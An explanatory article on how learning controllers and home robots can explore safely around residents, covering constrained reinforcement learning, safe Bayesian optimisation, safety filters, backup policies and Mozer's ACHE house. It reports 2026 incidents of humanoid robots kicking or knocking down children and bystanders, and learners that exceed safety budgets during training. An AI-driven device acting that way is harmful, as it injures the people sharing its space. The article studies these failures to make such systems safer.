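# Safety constraints for AI systems that experiment with physical devices around people in homes and care settings

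## What does it mean for a machine to experiment around people, and what can go wrong?

A learning controller changes its behavior based on the results of its earlier actions. For example, a heating controller might let a bedroom cool to 16 °C one night, instead of the usual 18 °C, to test whether the person sleeping there minds. If nobody touches the thermostat, the controller has saved some gas and learned something about the household. It also learns something if the sleeper wakes up cold and turns the dial, but only by making that person uncomfortable.

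The same problem arises whenever software that learns by trial and error controls a lamp, a door lock, a patient hoist or a robot arm. These are actuators, the engineering term for parts that change the physical world on command. Ambient assistance is the usual term for help that sensors and actuators built into the rooms of a home give the person who lives there.

### How a controller learns by trial

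The heating controller chooses a temperature based on what it observes, such as the hour, the weather and whether someone is in bed. The rule it follows is called its policy. In reinforcement learning, the designer defines a reward, a number that scores each outcome, instead of writing the policy by hand. The software then adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the reward. Here the reward might be the negative of the night's gas bill in euros, with another 3 subtracted if someone overrides the setting. An override is a person's correction of what the system did, made by using a switch, speaking, pushing the device or pressing a stop button.

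Suppose a night at 18 °C costs €2 and nobody complains, which gives a score of −2. The designer guessed that a night at 16 °C would cost €1 but lead someone to override the setting, so the controller starts with an estimate of −4 for 16 °C. If it always picks the setting with the better estimate, it will pick 18 °C every night. Because it never tries 16 °C, it will never correct that estimate, even if the sleeper has a thick duvet and the true score is −1. To correct it, the controller needs to take an exploratory action, which is one it takes at least partly to find out what the action does.

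A common learning rule moves the estimate part of the way towards each new observation:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (observed score − old estimate)

With α set to 0.5, one quiet night at 16 °C raises the estimate from −4 to −2.5. A second raises it to −1.75, which is higher than −2, so the policy changes. The designer decides how often the controller experiments. In the simplest scheme, it departs from its best guess with a small fixed probability, and at 5% a night it would experiment on about 18 nights a year.

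The controller can cause harm that its score doesn't measure. If a resident with dementia lies awake in the cold and never finds the dial, the controller will count the night as a success. Designers therefore add constraints, which are conditions that must hold whatever the score. A minimum of 17 °C rules out a trial at 16 °C, whereas a heavier penalty for cold rooms would only make the controller less likely to choose it. However, the minimum also prevents the controller from learning whether a resident with a duvet would be comfortable at 16 °C.

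### What the machine controls

Heaters, lights, valves, locks and ceiling hoists are fixed in place. A system that controls them can take only a few actions, and a designer can review most of these in advance. A radiator valve can't hit anyone, and the harm fixed equipment does tends to be slow and easy to miss, such as a room being too cold for a week.

No short list can cover the dangerous actions of a robot that moves among people, because an action's effect depends on things the robot may not have detected. For example, a sweep of the arm that is harmless in an empty kitchen is dangerous if a toddler has just walked in.

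Agents built on language models take instructions in ordinary words and send commands to fixed equipment, robots or both. An agent with access to the thermostat, the oven and the front door can do whatever those devices can do, in any order. Much of the uncertainty is about what an instruction means. For example, "Warm the kitchen up for Gran" should make the agent turn on the radiator, not the oven. Some robots are controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements.

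### Where unknown effects come from

Deliberate trials are the obvious source, but a machine that never explores on purpose can still do things whose effects nobody knows.

One way a machine can experiment around people is by working in a home it has never seen. In September 2026 the California company Figure published results for humanoid robots that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Market Business News reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots had practised these tasks elsewhere but had no training in the 30 homes. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model that had not learned from Figure's dataset of human behaviour. The completion rate doesn't show how many failures in the other 44% could have hurt someone, because a crumpled towel and a toppled lamp both count as failures.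 The World Economic Forum (2022) gave the example of a robot that "trips" on a carpet because its designers had not planned for carpets.

Software updates can also create hazards. After an update, a device may behave slightly differently from the version that the maker originally tested and the resident has got used to. Someone who has learned that a robot always waits at the kitchen door will walk through without looking, and the robot could hit them if an update makes it move through doorways faster.

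Small error rates add up in all of these cases. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them will be mistakes.

### The harms, and who is in the room

Research focuses mostly on collisions and falls. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity, standards or social effects. But people can be hurt at home in ways other than collision, several of which don't involve a robot.

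| Harm | How an unfamiliar action could cause it | What the resident may be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Impact and crushing | An arm swings through a space someone has just entered; a gripper closes too hard on a hand | Step back or pull free in time |
| Falls | A light goes off on the stairs; a robot topples against someone | Catch the rail, or get up again |
| Heat and cold | A shower valve runs hotter than usual; a bedroom cools overnight | Feel the change, or wake up |
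| Fire | A command switches on a hob with a tea towel lying on it | Notice the smoke and leave unaided |
| Being locked in or out | A door lock changes its schedule while someone is in the garden | Find a key or remember a code |
| Failure of an aid | A hoist stops halfway; a care robot misses a call for help after a fall | Manage without the aid |

The World Economic Forum gives the examples of a machine that misses a call for help and a bionic arm that spills a hot drink on its owner. In both cases, the machine is meant to help, and the person has arranged their life around it working.

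Engineers like to let a learning system begin with reversible actions, whose effects a later action can undo completely. Whether an action is reversible depends on the person as much as on the device. If a system mistakenly locks a resident out, unlocking the door a minute later in July undoes the mistake, but unlocking it after an hour in January doesn't undo the effects of the cold on the resident.

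Factories deal with much of this by keeping people and machines apart. BMW's account of its 2025 pilot of Figure's earlier robot at its South Carolina plant described extra safety barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News. A robot that hands someone a cup of tea can't work behind a partition. Bhargava, a technology columnist for Mint, points out that homes hold children, older people and pets, as well as adults with no training in working around machinery. People at home don't wear helmets or steel-toed boots, and they are asleep for a third of the day. A frail person can break a hip in a fall that would barely hurt a warehouse worker, so limits on contact force mean little unless they account for whose body the robot touches. A small child may treat the robot as a toy. A person with dementia may forget overnight what they were told about the robot, and may not recognise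 it in the morning.

### What is in homes and care settings in late 2026

Products that learn from their owners have been in homes for years. The Nest thermostat, on sale since 2011, builds its heating schedule partly from people's manual adjustments. Humanoid robots in homes are much newer and rarer. Rachman and colleagues put worldwide humanoid shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, but those figures cover all uses, not just homes. They also quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life in five to ten years.

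The clearest household case is NEO, a humanoid from the American company 1X that sells for $20,000 or $499 a month. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body under a knitted suit. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, the first owners get a robot that does only basic chores on its own. For anything else, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee in the United States steers the robot through a virtual-reality headset. In an early press trial, with a person steering throughout, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. 1X says US deliveries start in 2026, which Market Business News rightly treats as a company plan, not proof of wide use.

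NEO continues to learn after delivery. Each session in which a person steers the robot supplies training data for the model that all the robots run on, unless the owner declines to share it, so a lesson given in one kitchen can change how a robot behaves in another. The robots learn from human demonstration rather than by trial and error in the home, and the results arrive through updates. The unknown effects therefore come mainly from updates and unfamiliar homes. 1X blocks cooking entirely at first, and owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter, though SMARTmania points out that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it.

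Figure put its third-generation robot, the Figure 03, into homes for early testing in late 2025. A product-liability lawyer, writing on Mondaq in July 2026, states that this robot "learns in real time" but offers no evidence from Figure. The company's September trials don't support the claim, since Figure deliberately used robots that had not been trained in the test homes. The lawyer also warns of robots that topple, grip too hard or fail to tell a child from an adult. The Chinese maker Unitree sells a small humanoid, the R1, for $4,900, which is cheap enough that buyers may have no technical background.

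Research on care robots is well ahead of their routine use. Market Business News describes a 2025 review in *Geriatric Nursing* of 41 studies of robots that gave older people emotional support, physical assistance or help with managing their health. The reviewers found benefits for depression and quality of life, but raised concerns about usability and safety.

### The robot incidents of 2026

News outlets reported a series of accidents with humanoid robots in 2026, nearly all at shows, in shops or on the street. They blamed scripts, operators and faults, and none described a robot that was trying something out in order to learn.

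The best-known case happened on 1 June at a botanical garden in Urumqi, in western China, where a robot doing martial-arts moves kicked a boy in the stomach. *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China*, in Gadget Review, describes the routine as scripted. *Incident 1536*, in the AI Incident Database, lists remote operation among the systems involved and notes that nobody established the exact cause. If the kick was scripted or remotely controlled, the case is not evidence about exploration.

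In February, a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path during a show in Chengdu and knocked down an older spectator, who suffered soft-tissue injuries. China Newsweek's report on the news portal 凤凰网, *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), found that neither the Chengdu nor the Urumqi performance had a physical barrier around it. The report does not explain why the robot changed course, and it does not mention learning.

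On 21 March, a dancing robot in Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face from inside a cordoned-off area, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Humanoid Robot's Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026). The cordon alone was not enough to protect him. The robot failed to detect the child and carried on with its routine, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-written summary of news coverage. This was a sensing failure in a fixed programme, with no sign that the robot was learning.

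People were controlling the robots in two other cases. In March, a woman in her seventies went to hospital in Macau after a robot frightened her on the street. Police told reporters that an employee of a tutoring centre was operating it and that it never touched her, as Sol reported in *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026). The worst injury reported in the news in 2026 happened in November 2025, when a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl, who lost four teeth. A staff member was controlling it remotely and misjudged the distance, City News Service reported in *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*. The operator, not the robot, may have been learning, since a museum official described the operator's work as still in the "training and rehearsal stage", 凤凰网 reported.

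Faults account for several more:

- In footage from February, a Unitree G1 lost its balance at a show, thrashed on the ground and bloodied the nose of a man who had tried to catch it. Landymore, in *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, took the man to be its operator.
- In Xi'an in April, interference from drone signals disrupted a programmed dance and the robot grabbed a student, without injury, according to the OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026).
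- At a Beijing robot conference in August, a humanoid lost its remote connection, fell on its back and kept jerking until technicians pinned it down to switch it off, as Bhargava recounts in Mint.
- On 7 September in Shaoxing, an engineer started a robot's programme and seconds later it kicked the remote control out of the engineer's hand, as adn Noticias reported in *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026). The developers blamed a feedback fault in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español, in *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026).

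None of these accounts mentions learning either, but they are relevant to machines that learn, because a badly chosen exploratory movement would raise the same question of how a bystander can stop the robot. In Beijing, stopping the robot took several trained people, and in Shaoxing, the robot kicked away its own remote control. A resident alone at night would have no technicians to help and no remote control.

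The cause of two incidents remains unclear. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a robot, which then moved towards them and made kicking motions until staff stopped it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* lists programming, contact sensors and remote control as possible explanations. Restaurant robots in Texas and California moved erratically and broke dishes, and staff had to restrain one, according to the OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026). That summary doesn't establish whether learning played a part.

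"Learning was not involved" should also be read narrowly. Developers commonly train a humanoid's balance and footwork by reinforcement learning in simulation before the robot ships, so learning may well have shaped some of these movements months earlier. Video of a kick can't show whether it did, or whether an update had changed the software the week before. The lawyer writing on Mondaq expects anyone who sues over a robot injury to need the robot's decision logs, its sensor data and the exact model version running at the time. Investigators would need the same records to tell an experiment from a malfunction.

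## How can a learning system rule out a dangerous action before trying it?

To prevent an injury, the controller, or a component that monitors it, has to judge whether an action is safe before the device takes it, in a home where it may never have seen that action's effects. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) calls it unrealistic to ensure safety without prior knowledge of the system. Every method therefore starts from something people already trust, such as a setting the household has used for years, a model of how a room or a robot responds, or a second controller that can take over.

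### Limits on average and limits at every step

Researchers often state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process breaks a task into steps. At each step the controller observes the current state and picks an action. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. Each step earns a reward. The constrained version also charges a cost at each step and sets a budget, d, for the total:

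maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_r(π) is its average total reward over an episode (such as one night or one attempt to fetch a cup), and J_c(π) is its average total cost over an episode. For a robot crossing a room, the reward might grow as the robot nears its target, while each collision adds 1 to the cost. Keeping the two totals separate stops the robot from making up for extra collisions by arriving sooner.

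The budget limits only an average, which is a weakness where people are concerned. Suppose the cost is 1 for every night a bedroom falls below its minimum temperature, and the budget is 0.1 a day. A controller meets that budget exactly if it lets the room get too cold every tenth night, or if it keeps the room warm for 90 nights and then leaves it cold for ten in a row. If the cost counted collisions instead, the same budget would let a robot hit someone about 36 times a year.

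The proofs behind two of the newest algorithms, both described below, don't cover the seemingly obvious fix of setting the budget to zero. They require some policy whose average cost is strictly lower than the budget, which is impossible at zero because costs can't be negative.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms also meet the budget only once they have finished learning and may break it during training. Some don't meet it even then. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, with an established algorithm, constrained policy optimization. They set a budget of 0.05 falls per episode, but the algorithm settled at 0.96. The robot fell 37,364 times on average over all of training, more than twice as many times as with an algorithm that had no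 constraint. On an easier robot, a runner that moves in only two dimensions, the same algorithm kept to its budget, and the robot fell about 17 times.

A stricter rule sets a limit at every step, both during and after learning. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) applies this rule to quantities that a sensor can read, such as a temperature or the distance to an obstacle, and requires each reading to stay within its limit in every state the system visits.

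Several recent algorithms are proven to keep the expected cost within budget in every episode, including the first, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure that the designer chooses. This protects people during learning, unlike a budget that is met only at the end. A single episode can still exceed the budget, because the expected cost is an average over all the ways the episode could go.

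### Growing a set of safe settings

Engineers can use safe Bayesian optimisation when a controller has only a few numbers to tune. The controller fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to its measurements. For every setting, tried or untried, the model gives a predicted outcome and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty of the prediction. The standard deviation is small near settings the controller has already tried and grows with distance from them.

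The controller may choose only from its safe set, which contains the settings it has grounds to believe satisfy the constraint. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gives the usual test for membership, which compares a cautious estimate of the outcome with the threshold:

predicted value − β × standard deviation > threshold

A larger β makes the controller more cautious. Suppose a bedroom must not fall below 18 °C overnight and β is 2. The controller chooses a setpoint, the temperature the thermostat aims for, and predicts the coldest the room will get before morning.

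| Setpoint | Predicted overnight minimum | Prediction minus two standard deviations | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 19.5 ± 0.3 °C | 18.9 °C | Yes |
| 19.5 °C | 19.2 ± 0.4 °C | 18.4 °C | Yes |
| 19 °C | 18.8 ± 0.6 °C | 17.6 °C | No |
| 19 °C, after several nights at 19.5 °C | 18.8 ± 0.3 °C | 18.2 °C | Yes |

The predicted temperature for a setpoint of 19 °C was above the floor from the start, but it was too uncertain for the controller to allow that setpoint. The nights at 19.5 °C reduced the uncertainty enough to allow it, so the controller learned about 19 °C before trying it. If the room had lost heat faster than expected on those nights, lowering the prediction to 18.5 °C, the cautious estimate would have been 17.9 °C and the setpoint would have stayed off limits.

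A setting that passes can still break the limit. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, the chance is about 2% for a setting that only just passes and about 0.4% for 19 °C in the last row. If a setting breaks the limit because the model is wrong about the house, the room will be too cold every night at that setting until new readings correct the model. Wind and open windows also cause variation from night to night, which more readings will not reduce. The standard deviation has to include both the model's error and this nightly variation.

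The choice of β is a trade-off. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) warns that overly conservative bounds slow learning considerably. In its proof, the multiplier β grows with how much the measurements could have revealed and with the confidence the designer demands, rather than staying at a fixed value like 2.

To choose which safe setting to try next, the algorithm identifies settings that might be the best and settings whose trial might add new ones to the safe set, then picks the most uncertain of them. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), a paper on small four-rotor drones, notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie on the edge of the safe set. Trying those settings is efficient for learning, but in a bedroom it means spending many of the trial nights at the coldest temperature the calculation allows.

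All this depends on outcomes changing gradually as the setting changes. The proof in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the outcome can change. Suppose lowering the setpoint by one degree lowers the overnight minimum by at most 1.2 degrees. The cautious estimate for 20 °C was 18.9 °C, so every setpoint down to 19.25 °C is safe, because 18.9 − 1.2 × 0.75 = 18.0. The quadrotor algorithm doesn't use this constant and relies on the Gaussian process alone, but somebody still has to choose how smoothly outcomes vary in that model.

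Growing the safe set step by step also limits what the controller can find. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the largest reachable safe set as everything the controller could add by repeating the expansion indefinitely from its first safe setting. The controller can't reach safe options beyond an unsafe gap. For example, a robot arm might safely pass a cup to the left or right of someone's chair but not across their lap. If it starts on the left and changes its path a little at a time, it will never find the route on the right.

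In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), the algorithm is guaranteed not to violate its constraints only if the confidence estimates hold.

### From one setting to a whole policy

A setpoint is a single number. The policy that moves a robot arm may be a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, and no computer can keep a list of the safe combinations. ActSafe, the algorithm that As and colleagues developed, deals with this by learning how the world responds to actions and testing each policy against that model. It works as follows:

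1. The algorithm fits a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, with an uncertainty attached. Any version of the physics that fits the data within that uncertainty counts as plausible.
2. For a candidate policy, it looks for the plausible version of the physics in which the policy would incur the highest cost.
3. It may run the policy only if even that cost is within the budget.
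4. In an early phase, it picks the permitted policy that should lead to the states it knows least about. Later it picks the permitted policy that should earn the most reward.

In simulated tests on two classic balancing problems, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe stayed within the safety limits throughout ten episodes of learning. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty broke the limits, and so did an algorithm that explored freely. ActSafe ended with a somewhat lower reward than either because it was more cautious.

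The team then gave the algorithm camera images and three navigation tasks. Across ten runs, it violated the constraints much less than the three algorithms they compared it with. But each learner first had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which safety didn't count, because a neural network with random starting values can't estimate its own uncertainty. The warm-up stood in for practice in a supervised setting, according to As and colleagues. A home could not supply such a warm-up. A heating controller that made a decision every five minutes would take almost two years to collect that many steps.

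Finding the worst plausible version of the physics exactly is also too hard, so practical versions of such algorithms approximate it. Vignola and colleagues' algorithm instead samples a number of possible versions of the physics and requires the policy to stay within budget in every one. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth, and the algorithm tightens the budget slightly to allow for the remaining difference. ActSafe spends its early phase on learning alone, whereas this algorithm follows the safe policy with the highest reward and adds exploration only when it would learn too little from that policy. In a home, that should mean fewer trials whose only purpose is to gather data.

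The team tested this algorithm on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a tyre obstacle, with a controller that issued 60 commands a second. They first recorded 25,000 steps of driving under a safe but mediocre policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The car's driving improved and its safety penalty stayed within the set limit. A version that checked only the average prediction incurred higher penalties.

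The safety limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and it allowed minor contact with the tyres. A robot near someone's ankles would need a far lower limit. The version on the car also used five neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, and Vignola and colleagues state that the safety proofs don't apply to it. The car's good record is evidence that the approach can work on a physical machine, but the proofs don't account for that record.

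### Filters that check each action

A safety filter is a component outside the learned policy that checks each proposed action and blocks or alters the unsafe ones. It doesn't depend on how the policy works, so the same filter can stay in place when the maker updates the policy.

The filter that Dalal and colleagues designed makes the smallest change to the action that keeps a sensor reading within its limit. It uses a simple model of what the action will do over one step:

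next reading ≈ current reading + g × action

Here g is how strongly the action affects the reading in the current state, and a small neural network estimates it from past data. If the predicted reading is within the limit, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise it computes a correction:

λ = (g × proposed action + current reading − limit) / g²

corrected action = proposed action − λ × g

Suppose a motor controls a shower valve. The water is at 38 °C, the limit is 41 °C, and each step of the motor warms the water by 0.5 °C, so g = 0.5. The policy outputs ten steps, which would bring the water to 43 °C. Then λ = (0.5 × 10 + 38 − 41) / 0.25 = 8, and the corrected action is 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6 steps, which brings the water to 41 °C. When an action has several parts, such as the motors of an arm, g becomes a list of numbers and the same arithmetic applies. The calculation takes three lines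 of code.

The model learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions in each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside a boundary. With the filter in place, the learner then never crossed the boundary in ten runs of each task. The common alternative of subtracting points whenever the learner came near the boundary still led to many violations at all six widths tested for the penalty zone.

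The random episodes ended whenever the object crossed the boundary, so the record of zero violations covers only the period after them. A manufacturer could turn a shower valve at random in an empty cubicle, but not while someone is using the shower.

Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that only one constraint matters at a time. In a kitchen, a robot arm might have a child on one side and a hot pan on the other, so backing away from one would bring it closer to the other. Dalal and colleagues suggest merging such limits into one, for example by tracking the distance to the nearest obstacle, but they tried this only briefly on their simplest task. The filter also needs a margin because a moving object can't stop at once. In the ball tasks, the filter began correcting the ball's movement a tenth of the way in from the wall.

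A control barrier function builds this slowing-down into the rule. The designer writes a formula, h, that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only actions that keep h from shrinking too fast, and the closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may shrink. Suppose an arm must stay at least half a metre from a person, so h is the distance minus 0.5 m. Suppose also that h may fall by at most 20% every tenth of a second. When the arm is 1.5 m away, h is 1.0 m and may drop to 0.8 m, then to 0.64 m. At half a metre, h is zero and may not drop at all. If the person steps closer, the arm has to retreat, so the rule works only if the arm can move away fast enough.

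Before a predictive filter allows an action, it checks whether the system could still reach a safe state afterwards. If not, it carries out the last safe plan it found. Suppose a robot carrying a kettle moves towards a doorway at one metre per second and needs 60 cm to stop. A filter that checks only the next tenth of a second, or 10 cm of travel, may approve the action. A predictive filter would make the robot brake while it still had room to stop before the doorway. Vignola and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation, because the computer has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

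Researchers disagree about whether filters help or hinder learning. As and colleagues warn that a filter can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, since nothing directs the learner towards the safe actions from which it would learn most. In experiments by Dalal and colleagues, the filter sped up learning, and the learner learned nothing on the spaceship tasks without it. Those results may depend on the tasks, because a violation ended the episode, so a filter that prevented violations also gave the learner more practice.

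### Backup and recovery policies

A backup policy is a trusted controller that takes over when the learned policy may break a constraint. For a heating controller, it could simply hold the room at 20 °C, but deciding when to switch to it is hard.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that checks each action against a cost budget before taking it. SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the system takes the action and then hands over to the backup. It allows the action only if the total is below the budget. For example, if the budget is 1 and the robot has used 0.3, it may take an action with a forecast of 0.5, because the total is 0.8. If the forecast is 0.8, the total is 1.1, so the backup takes over. (The full version gives later costs less weight.) The forecast rises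 with the model's uncertainty, so the algorithm switches to the backup early in unfamiliar situations.

The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those used to train the backup policy, and it stayed within its cost budget throughout. They also ran it on a physical race car that had to get past three tyres, using a backup policy from a simulator. In five runs, the car learned to earn roughly twice the backup's reward and stayed within its cost budget throughout training. Further runs that began with a policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving gave similar results. The costs covered hitting tyres and leaving the arena, so the experiments did not test how the car would behave around people.

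Stopping, the most obvious backup, isn't always safe. A patient hoist that stops halfway leaves someone hanging in a sling. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier method for assuming an emergency stop that can in effect freeze time in any state. In one of their simulated tasks, a hand-written braking backup kept the robot within its constraint, but the robot learned more slowly than with a backup that could already do a related task.

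In the SafeExplorer algorithm, the designer defines a safe region around a normal state, in this case standing upright. Whenever the robot leaves that region, a recovery policy takes over, steers it back to the normal state, and then returns control to the learner.

If the algorithm treats the recovery policy's actions as the learner's own, it learns the wrong things from them. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore update the learner only on the steps where it was in control, but still count what happened afterwards towards the result. They also train the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only when the recovery succeeded.

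The method was tested on three simulated robots, with ten runs each, and compared with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) without a recovery policy.

| Simulated robot | Average training falls with PPO | Average training falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction when falls from training the recovery policy count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
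| Ant, a four-legged walker | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is the fairer measure for a first robot because the recovery policy also had to learn by falling. The reduction grows if a maker reuses the recovery policy for many training runs. Either way, two of the robots still fall hundreds of times, which would be far too many near a frail person. Daneshmand and colleagues claim only to reduce falls, and say that fewer falls in simulation do not guarantee safety in the real world.

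In their experiments, safety also depended heavily on the quality of the recovery policy. On Ant, 8.7% of the policy's interventions ended in a fall. With a fourth simulated robot, a two-legged walker, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as having none. The researchers advise measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it to protect a learner.

### What the guarantees assume, and what a home breaks

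The methods differ in what they need to know at the start and in how much their mathematics proves.

| Method | What it needs at the start | What it assumes about the world | What the proof covers | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Bayesian optimisation | At least one safe setting | Outcomes change smoothly; confidence bounds hold | Every trial, with high probability | Simulated and physical systems with few settings |
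| ActSafe (As and colleagues) | At least one safe policy | Smooth physics, random noise and a calibrated model | Expected cost in every episode, with high probability | Simulation |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | A cautious policy that is safe in every plausible version of the physics | Same as ActSafe | Same as ActSafe | Simulation and a physical race car |
| Sampling-based method (Vignola and colleagues) | A policy that is safe with room to spare in every plausible version of the physics | Same as ActSafe | Same as ActSafe, but only with Gaussian processes | Simulation and a physical race car |
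| Action-correcting filter (Dalal and colleagues) | Data from past actions | Each action has a nearly linear effect over one step; one constraint matters at a time | The correction is the smallest possible if the model is right | Simulation |
| SafeExplorer (Daneshmand and colleagues) | A working recovery policy and a hand-drawn safe region | The recovery policy doesn't change during learning | How the learner updates, not how often it falls | Simulation |

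A model is "calibrated" if its predicted ranges contain the true outcome at the predicted rate. All six methods also need a constraint that someone can write down as a number.

Bedroom heating comes close to meeting these conditions. The household already uses a setting it knows is safe, rooms warm and cool gradually, and a minimum temperature is easy to state. Calibration is the weak point, because a model fitted during a mild autumn may give error margins that are far too narrow for a January gale or a night when someone leaves the window open.

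The proofs also assume that the physics stays the same while the algorithm learns. In the formal version of ActSafe, a policy that enters the safe set never leaves it. But a resident's health can change, so a night temperature that suited them in October may be dangerous after they come home from hospital, even though the room behaves as before. The practical version of ActSafe checks policies against its latest model, but this doesn't help if nobody has raised the minimum temperature.

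The smoothness assumption fails for robots that touch things. As a gripper pushes a cup harder, the cup stays upright until it suddenly tips over. The noise assumption fails too, because the proofs treat disturbances as small random errors, and a toddler running into the room is not a small random error. In simulations by Wendl and colleagues, SOOPER stayed within budget under a different kind of noise, which randomly changed each action by up to an eighth of its full range. But those changes were still random, whereas a child may run straight towards the robot out of curiosity.

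Some constraints, such as "don't frighten her" or "leave the walking frame where he can reach it", are harder to put into numbers than a minimum temperature of 18 °C or a minimum distance of half a metre. Some researchers use language models to infer such constraints from instructions or images.

The algorithms tested on the race car also learn in separate episodes, and the system is reset to a starting position after each one. A home or care setting can't be reset this way after a kitchen spill or a resident's lost night of sleep. Both teams list learning without resets as an open problem.

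The best reply to these objections is that a cautious starting policy and a good backup can make up for some of what the learner doesn't know. The proof for SOOPER requires a safe backup and a timely switch to it, but not a sensible learned policy. Engineers can test a simple backup much more thoroughly than a policy that keeps changing. The experiments give this some support. Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER from three backups with different levels of caution, each suited to a different gap between simulation and reality, and it met its constraints with all three.

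The backup is only a partial fix because the decision to switch to it still relies on a learned forecast. If the model can't represent a toddler, the predicted risk won't rise when one runs in, and the backup won't take over. Some backups also act slowly. A cold bedroom may take an hour to warm up, so backup heating has to start well before the room reaches its minimum temperature. Limits that don't depend on a learned model can cover some of these cases. For example, a mechanical valve that never passes water above 41 °C works even if every prediction is wrong, though it also blocks hotter water when it would be harmless, such as for filling a bucket.

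## How have learning controllers for lights, heating and appliances been limited in occupied homes?

Lamps and heaters were among the first devices that learning software controlled in occupied homes. The main safeguard was to try only actions that would matter little if they went wrong. In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, installed a system called ACHE (adaptive control of home environments) in his home, a former schoolhouse near Boulder. Mozer's *The Neural Network House* (1998) describes the system, which could operate 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, two space heaters, a water heater and a gas furnace.

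### A house that tested its owner

ACHE's goal was to minimize a single dollar cost that combined energy use and discomfort. Mozer priced discomfort with a "misery-to-dollars conversion factor". In the lighting trial, each manual correction added $0.01 to this cost for every device the resident adjusted. If electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, one cent runs a 100-watt bulb for nearly an hour and a half, so ACHE would risk a correction to one device to save that much electricity.

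Mozer explored two ways of setting this factor, neither of which includes the cost of an injury. The first estimates the productivity residents lose when ACHE ignores their wishes, which would value a retired person's discomfort at close to nothing. The second adjusts the factor over several months according to what residents are willing to pay for gas and electricity, which would give less comfort to people who are short of money.

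The first time someone entered a room, ACHE left the light off because it initially assumed the person had no preference. If the person switched the light on, ACHE chose the lowest brightness next time, then a higher one each time the person turned it up. It needed three or four visits to find the dimmest setting the person would accept.

After that, ACHE kept exploring with a probability of 0.05, each time choosing the setting with the next lower energy use. A test therefore usually dimmed the light by one step, although a test from the dimmest setting would leave the room dark. Many learning systems instead explore by picking an action at random, which in a house could mean switching off every lamp in the room.

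Suppose a lamp uses 0.4 cents of electricity in an evening at medium brightness and 0.2 cents at low. ACHE estimates the cost of the low setting at 0.9 cents because the resident has turned the lamp up before, so it normally chooses medium.

| What happens at the low setting | Observed cost (cents) | New estimate (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| First test, no correction | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Second test, no correction | 0.2 | 0.54 |
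| Third test, no correction | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Fourth test, no correction | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| The resident turns the lamp up | 1.2 | 0.62 |

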